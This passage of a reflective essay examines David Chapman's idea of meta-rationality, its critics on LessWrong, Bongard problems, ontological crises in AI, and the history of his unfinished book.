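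He concludes that nobody should be very confident about a complex subject, such as superintelligence, when nobody has a sophisticated model of it. A Bayesian can assign a number to any well-defined claim, and the number doesn't show whether it comes from a tested theory or a vague guess. This warning is useful, but it counts against confident predictions of safety as much as confident predictions of disaster.

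In a comment on *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to the first half of the argument. He says that if someone tells you a shop is 500 meters away, it is useful to know how many meters off the estimate might be, and a degree of truth between 0 and 1 doesn't provide that. In the eggplant example, he says the interesting problem is how people use context to work out what a speaker means. A Bayesian model can treat the speaker's intention as one more unknown. Since people who ask about water in a refrigerator are usually thirsty, "water" probably means something to drink.

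Wentworth's reply handles the dialogue better than degrees of truth do. It does not answer Chapman's wider argument, because someone still has to build a model that includes thirst, laboratories and whatever else might matter. Wentworth grants that Bayesianism offers little or no guidance on how to solve these problems, though he thinks it does not hinder solving them. He also agrees that people should think in terms of large models. Ngo has since said that beginning his essay with degrees of truth was a mistake, because his main point was about models.

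### Other citations and resemblances

An unnamed guest author makes a stronger claim for Chapman in the Psychology of Technology Institute's *AI Ethics & Meta-Rationality* (2020). The essay quotes his definition of meta-rationality and calls such thinking "vital for AI alignment" because it helps people consider how different approaches to AI suit different goals. The author borrows an example from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize reward, so it may be easier to align such a system with moral theories that also call for maximizing something, as utilitarianism does. A technical choice could then settle a moral question that nobody has discussed. The example is good, but Gabriel arrived at it without Chapman's vocabulary, and the essay does not describe any alignment research that used meta-rationality.

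The Topos Institute's *The Sun is Good* (2025) mentions Chapman in one sentence, as recommended reading. The essay is about software that helps people write down and compare their models of the world. In its main example, a couple argue over studies of sunscreen, but one of them wants to feel listened to, and the other dislikes pressure and half-religiously believes that the sun is good. Making both models explicit might have shown them what they were really arguing about. The essay is not alignment research, though its subject is close to Ngo's interest in clashing frames.

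Gordon Worley, who has written about alignment on LessWrong, shares Chapman's vocabulary. He describes metarationality as recognizing the limits of rationality without forgetting how useful it is. He also connects it with Zen meditation, which he describes as a way to experience reality with as few categories as possible. Chapman's technical examples are instead about finding better categories.

Live Theory, a project by the alignment researcher Sahil, resembles Chapman's work without citing it. Researchers usually generalize by finding a fixed formula and substituting values into it, much as a mass email inserts each name into a template. Sahil expects a period in which AI is only mildly creative but very cheap and fast. Researchers could then write down an informal insight and have AI turn it into a different formal theory for each setting, as it might write every guest a personal email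 from one set of instructions. Sahil and his collaborators call such insights "post-formal". They suggest that "deception" and "power-seeking", for which no single definition has worked, may need to be handled this way.

Under Live Theory, AI would do much of the informal fitting that Chapman describes, but someone would still have to judge whether a given formal version of "deception" captured what mattered.

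Writers who call alignment pre-paradigmatic often argue from Kuhn or from scientific method without mentioning Chapman. Ngo, too, now argues that scientific practice is a better guide to problems like alignment than Bayesian epistemology, because the correct theory is usually not among those scientists are considering, and they must first invent it.

### When an AI changes its ontology

Alignment researchers also study ontological crises, which sound like ontological remodeling but concern the AI's categories instead of the researchers' own. An AI faces an ontological crisis if its goal refers to things that no longer appear in its improved model of the world. A researcher is remodeling when they split "deception" into two kinds of behavior, for example.

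De Blanc's 2011 paper on such crises treats each ontology as a finite set of states, with rules for how the agent's actions lead from one state to another. He looks for probabilistic mappings between the old states and the new ones that preserve the effects of actions as closely as possible. The agent can then value a new state *t* by averaging the values of the old states *s* to which it corresponds:

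*U*ₙₑᵥᵥ(*t*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *t*) *U*ₒₗd(*s*).

As an invented example, suppose a robot's old map has a kitchen worth 1 and a hall worth 0. Its new map adds a doorway, and the mapping matches the doorway to either the kitchen or the hall, with equal probability, so the doorway is worth 0.5.

The method takes the new ontology as given. It translates the robot's goal to the new map but does not explain how the robot came up with the concept of a doorway, or assess whether adding doorways to the map was a good idea. Chapman judges new categories by how well they serve a purpose, but he does not explain how to translate the purpose into those categories. His test works only if the purpose survives the change, and in an ontological crisis the purpose is stated in the categories that the agent is giving up.

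### Chapman's own view of AI

Chapman's view of AI risk draws little on the alignment literature. In *Better without AI*, his main example of harm from existing AI is the recommendation software that large internet companies use to hold people's attention and sell advertising, which he blames for worsening political conflict. He thinks AI safety researchers have focused too much on extreme scenarios and have found few interventions that are likely to work. He prefers measures that would help against several dangers, such as less data collection and better computer security.

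Even people who fear a superintelligence have good reason to support those measures. But an extreme danger is no less likely just because the interventions against it are weak, so his argument supports adding work on moderate catastrophes more than dropping work on extreme ones.

In a February 2026 essay, Chapman argues that as coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little help, take over the rational part of programming, people are left with the meta-rational part. When he was looking for a web framework, for example, an agent could have checked all 71 features, but someone had to see that the features were the wrong thing to compare. He thinks AI could in principle learn to do the meta-rational part too.

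## Whether meta-rationality can be taught or tested

If AI takes over more routine technical work, as Chapman thinks likely, people will need a way to learn the meta-rational part and to tell whether they have learned it. His critics, mostly on LessWrong, doubt that he offers either. They complain that he never demonstrates the skill, that good reasoners already have it, and that his claims about it can't be shown to be wrong.

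### Does Chapman ever show it?

*David Chapman resisting or embracing meta rationality* is a LessWrong discussion of an essay Chapman wrote in 2022. One commenter complained that Chapman keeps saying what meta-rationality is not, without ever doing or showing it. The essay recommended more than four hours of podcasts, and the commenter saw little point in searching through them for a small amount of useful material.

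A defender answered by adapting an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a tourist in Cambridge asks where the university is. No single building is the university, so the question has no simple answer. Another commenter replied that a helpful local would still point out the Senate House, name some colleges and offer to show the rest on a map. This is a good reply because people can learn from examples before anyone can define what the examples have in common.

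The opening of *In the Cells of the Eggplant* suggests that the book will teach what makes some people's technical work look like magic. The same commenter wanted either evidence that Chapman's techniques could bring readers to that level or an introduction that taught those techniques, and found neither. The opening should say that the book doesn't yet teach this.

Chapman had already conceded much of this in a 2022 essay, where he calls his unfinished book "mostly promises, not explanations" and says most people will have to work meta-rationality out for themselves or be lucky enough to find a mentor. In *Meta-rational practices*, Chapman (2024) goes further and says that a technical manual for it cannot exist, because any task that a definite method can handle calls only for rationality in his sense. He still thinks there are "hundreds of pages" of practical advice to give, which he compares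 to a wilderness guidebook that describes landmarks and suggests equipment.

Chapman's definitions explain why there is no manual, but they would not excuse a lack of examples, and he has since supplied some. In one, a team has a tidy model of how a new disease spreads, but it omits growing religious opposition to the harsh countermeasures because nobody can quantify it, so the predictions could be badly wrong. The meta-rational question is whether the team can turn the model into a qualitative one that still gives useful guidance. Chapman included many more brief examples in *Meta-rational maxims*, on Meaningness, after readers commented on an earlier draft.

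Chapman also wrote a case study of penicillin that gives much of the credit to Norman Heatley. Heatley invented an important chemical separation method and built automated laboratory equipment, which was unheard of in British academic biology at the time. Chapman says people dismissed this as technician's work.

The complaint was therefore fair in 2022 but is weaker now. The examples make Chapman's meaning reasonably clear, but they don't show that his concept helps anyone, because Heatley managed without it and Chapman is again writing with hindsight.

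### Do good reasoners already do it?

Yudkowsky's *37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong* (2008) summarizes a series of posts that overlap with Chapman's work on categories. In one of them, *Disguised Queries*, a factory worker sorts furry blue eggs called "bleggs" from smooth red cubes called "rubes". Nearly all bleggs contain vanadium and nearly all rubes contain palladium. If a blue egg turns out to contain palladium, the useful question is which metal the factory can get out of it, and it is pointless to argue about whether it is really a blegg. Chapman's cook similarly only needs to know whether the old eggplant will make a decent moussaka.

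The reader who objected to Chapman's use of "rationality" on Meaningness also cited *37 Ways* and said that ontological remodeling was already part of their "bag of tricks" for solving problems. A LessWrong member called Viliam made a related complaint about the psychologist Robert Kegan's stages of adult development, the highest of which Chapman connects with meta-rationality. The blogger drossbucket quotes the complaint in *Metarationality* (2017). LessWrong had given Viliam a large set of mental tools, such as Bayes' theorem and a list of common biases, while Kegan's theory looked to Viliam like a single idea that its fans applied to everything. Viliam thought the theory might deserve a place in the set, but that calling it "post-rational" was just a way of claiming to be smarter than other people.

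drossbucket agrees that it is "obnoxious" to tell critics they haven't reached a high enough stage, and finds the evidence for the stages unimpressive. But drossbucket thinks there are other, more concrete ideas in this area. For example, new mathematics students may expect a proof to derive everything from axioms. In practice, mathematicians leave out most of the steps, and students have to develop a sense of which ones to keep.

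Chapman accepts much of the complaint. He has said on Twitter that he doesn't mainly mean the LessWrong community when he criticizes rationalists, and that much of its best work is meta-rational by his definition. In *An exercise* (2019), on Meaningness, he says the same of most people who work with rational systems at a moderately advanced level. This leaves him with the more modest claim that people would use the skill better if they had a name for it and practiced it deliberately.

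The modest claim is plausible, because people can accept an idea and still not act on it. The reader who cited *37 Ways* wondered whether they had once been the kind of rationalist Chapman meant. They had come to believe from LessWrong that formal, scientific methods must exist, and they had given up on human-computer interaction as a field because it lacked them. A LessWrong commenter saw a similar gap in teaching. In their experience, physics students have to work out how a few principles apply to unfamiliar problems, while engineering students get an equation and apply it six times. The commenter found it extremely difficult to explain the difference to an engineering professor.

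Yudkowsky replied to Chapman directly in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018). His main example is the triangle inequality. For any three points *A*, *B* and *C*,

*d*(*A*, *C*) ≤ *d*(*A*, *B*) + *d*(*B*, *C*),

so going straight from *A* to *C* is never longer than going through *B*. This is true of a maze even if a traveler doesn't know the distances, or prefers a longer route because someone in the group uses a wheelchair and the short one has stairs. The inequality is a law about all routes, and only sometimes a tool for choosing one. Yudkowsky thinks probability theory is a law of this kind. In his view, people who think in terms of toolboxes mistake it for advice to throw away every other tool.

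This is a good answer to the objection that people can't do the full Bayesian calculation, but it doesn't answer the small-world argument. Probability theory applies once someone has listed the possibilities, just as the triangle inequality applies once a maze has points and distances.

The remaining disagreement is over whether anyone should expect to find laws for that earlier step. In a comment that drossbucket quotes, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone telling Archimedes not to bother with the mathematics of projectiles, because people can already judge by eye where one will land. Mathematical physics gradually took over much of that work, and Alexander thinks a theory of reasoning might do the same. Chapman replied that a tidy system for thinking would be hugely valuable, but he strongly believes that none exists and that looking for one takes effort away from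 finding useful, untidy rules of thumb. Neither of them can settle this by argument, but some people can look for the theory while others collect rules of thumb.

### What Chapman offers a learner

In his draft chapter on learning, Chapman compares meta-rationality to medicine, which students learn partly from books and partly from practice and a mentor. He recommends what Schön called reflection-in-action, in which people using a formal method watch how well it is working and ask whether another approach would suit their purpose better. They need to know the method well enough to have attention to spare for this.

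The mentor's job is to point out moments when this matters. Chapman invents a conversation in which a data science student has spent a week on a clever algorithm for studying predators and prey. The algorithm avoids having to consider every pair of species. The advisor asks how many species there are, and the answer is a little over 1,000, which makes about a million pairs. If each pair takes fewer than 1,000 arithmetic operations, the whole job takes at most about

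10³ × 10³ × 10³ = 10⁹ operations.

A computer could do that in about a minute, or a few hours at worst. The student objects, correctly, that the simple method would fail with a million species, but nobody has asked for that many, and the student wants to graduate this year. The advisor then has the student draw lessons from the week, some specific (estimate the size of a problem before optimizing) and some general (try the most obvious approach first).

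This is good advice, and many supervisors who have never heard of meta-rationality would give it. The example also suggests that part of the skill is easier to teach than Chapman's talk of apprenticeship implies, since "What is this for?" and "How big is it?" could go on a checklist. A checklist would help less with deciding what else to ask in a new situation.

Chapman's drafts also contain exercises, most of which ask readers to recall their own experiences, such as a project with problems that ordinary fixes didn't solve. A reader on Meaningness wanted tasks more like those in a mathematics textbook, where a chapter can seem easy until one tries the problems. The reader suggested writing a convincing case that the new definition of "planet" is sensible, and then another that it is idiotic. Chapman wrote in a 2022 essay that toy exercises won't teach meta-rationality, but his introduction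 to the subject uses a set of puzzles, which this reader thought had helped.

### Bongard problems

The puzzles are Bongard problems, which come from Mikhail Bongard's book *Pattern Recognition* (1970). As *On Bongard problems and the shape of thought* (2025) explains, the solver sees six pictures on the left and six on the right, and has to find what all the pictures on the left have in common that those on the right lack. Here is an invented one, in words:

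| Left | Right |
|---|---|
| Three dots | Four dots |
| Three nested circles | Four nested circles |
| A triangle | A square |
| A star with three arms | A star with four arms |
| A zigzag of three lines | A zigzag of four lines |
| A flower with three petals | A flower with four petals |

The table makes the problem trivial because it already lists what to count. Someone who sees only the drawings, which vary in size and shading, has to work that out. The solver might first try size and then shading, but both sides have large and small shapes, and dark and light ones. Next, the solver might count the separate objects in each picture. This works for the dots and circles, but the triangle, square, stars, zigzags and flowers are each a single object. Counting works for these only if the solver stops treating each shape as one thing and counts the triangle's sides, the arms in the next picture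 and the petals in another. The rule is that each picture on the left has three of something and each picture on the right has four. Checking it against all twelve pictures is routine.

Linhares (2000), in *A glimpse at the metaphysics of Bongard problems*, asks whether the objects in such puzzles exist before anyone interprets them. In this puzzle, the triangle is one object or three lines depending on which rule the solver is testing.

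Chapman likes the puzzles because they show technical people a small example of meta-rationality with "no woo". Checking a proposed rule is rational in his sense, but he thinks no set of instructions that a person could consciously follow would let them reliably find a rule. He allows that a much longer set might exist, too long to fit in an ordinary book.

Someone who solves a Bongard problem has shown that they can drop one description of what they see and try another, but not that they would do so at work. The puzzle's designer has guaranteed that there is an answer, chosen twelve relevant pictures and told the solver what counts as success. When Chapman was choosing a web framework, working out what would count as success was much of the job. A LessWrong commenter also pointed out that Bongard problems resemble Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard part of IQ tests, so a high score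 might only reflect general reasoning ability.

Chapman doesn't cite a controlled test of whether any of this training works, and his critics on LessWrong don't mention one. The closest evidence he offers is a 2019 study by Ruthanne Huising of managers who, as he describes it, were trained in meta-rationality and shown how their whole companies operated. One said "it was like the sun rose for the first time". About half of them left line management for jobs redesigning the organization, usually with lower rewards. The experience clearly affected them, but changing jobs is not evidence of better judgment. The managers also learned a great deal about their companies, so the effect may not have come from the training in meta-rationality.

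### Could anyone show it to be wrong?

The harshest of these critics accused Chapman of "pretending to be wise". The critic said that Chapman claims to share the goals of rationality but adds comfortable methods that nobody holds to any standard of accuracy or effectiveness, and that his readers waste months or years building on them. Another commenter asked what evidence there was that readers had been harmed.

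Another skeptic asked how anyone could know that meta-rationality exists if people can't explain it in rational terms. The skeptic argued that someone could equally claim there is a "sigma-rationality" that meta-rationalists can't understand. A defender admitted that nothing prevents this, but said that people can see the gaps that formal methods leave and look for ways to fill them. This is a better defense than saying that critics can't understand, because anyone can check whether a gap is there. For example, the astronomer whose software reports cheese on the moon can see that something is missing without any special insight.

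One commenter proposed an ideological Turing test, in which people try to state a view they don't hold so well that judges can't tell them from real believers. If rationalists could pass as meta-rationalists, that might refute the claim that meta-rationalists understand something rationalists can't. One defender would trust only meta-rationalists as judges and said that anyone who passed must be thinking like a meta-rationalist. On those terms, no result could count against the idea. Another reply was that meta-rationality isn't a single point of view that someone could imitate. This objection is fairer, because sounding like a meta-rationalist doesn't prove that someone has the skill.

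A better test would look at results. Chapman says that meta-rational judgments "can never be correct or incorrect, by rational standards", but he also says they can be wise or unwise and have good or bad consequences, which researchers could compare. They might randomly assign half of a group of data science students to Chapman's exercises and give the others the same amount of ordinary technical teaching. Later, every student would get projects with a flaw in their setup, such as a model that leaves out public opposition. Graders who didn't know which training each student had received would record which students noticed the flaw and what they did about it. If both groups did equally well, that would be evidence against the training. Such a test would cover only flaws that the researchers already knew about, so it would provide little evidence about inventing new categories.

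### The unfinished book

One LessWrong commenter compared Chapman's writing to a banquet where the appetizers never end and the main course never arrives. The history of his book gives this some support. By 2020 he had finished only two of its five parts, both background. He began publishing drafts of the part about meta-rationality itself in early 2024. He published the penicillin case study on Meaningness that April, and the chapter on learning and the first chapter on software in May. In January 2025 he published *Meta-rational software development*, a list of readings from his research for the software chapters.

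Around that time, Chapman abandoned the book partway through. In his February 2026 essay *When engineering gets 100% meta-rational*, on Meaningness, he gives three reasons: it had become a much larger project than he expected, its explanations came in the wrong order, and fewer people were interested than he had hoped. He also considers starting again, because he suspects that AI coding agents will make meta-rational skill far more valuable. He acknowledges that he would benefit if readers believed this.

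The problem with the book's order of explanation is more telling than its abandonment or the low interest in it, which are not much evidence against its ideas. Readers had told Chapman about the same problem. He says the drafts began with "very abstract, dry generalities" and only slowly reached specific cases. In 2017, drossbucket had described reading several early posts full of general terms and missing the point completely. Chapman's new idea is to begin with many examples from software development and work up to general lessons.

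He has since published some long examples, including the web framework decision (May 2026) and the essay on HIV (July). He has not announced that he has restarted the book in the title of any post on his list up to late July.
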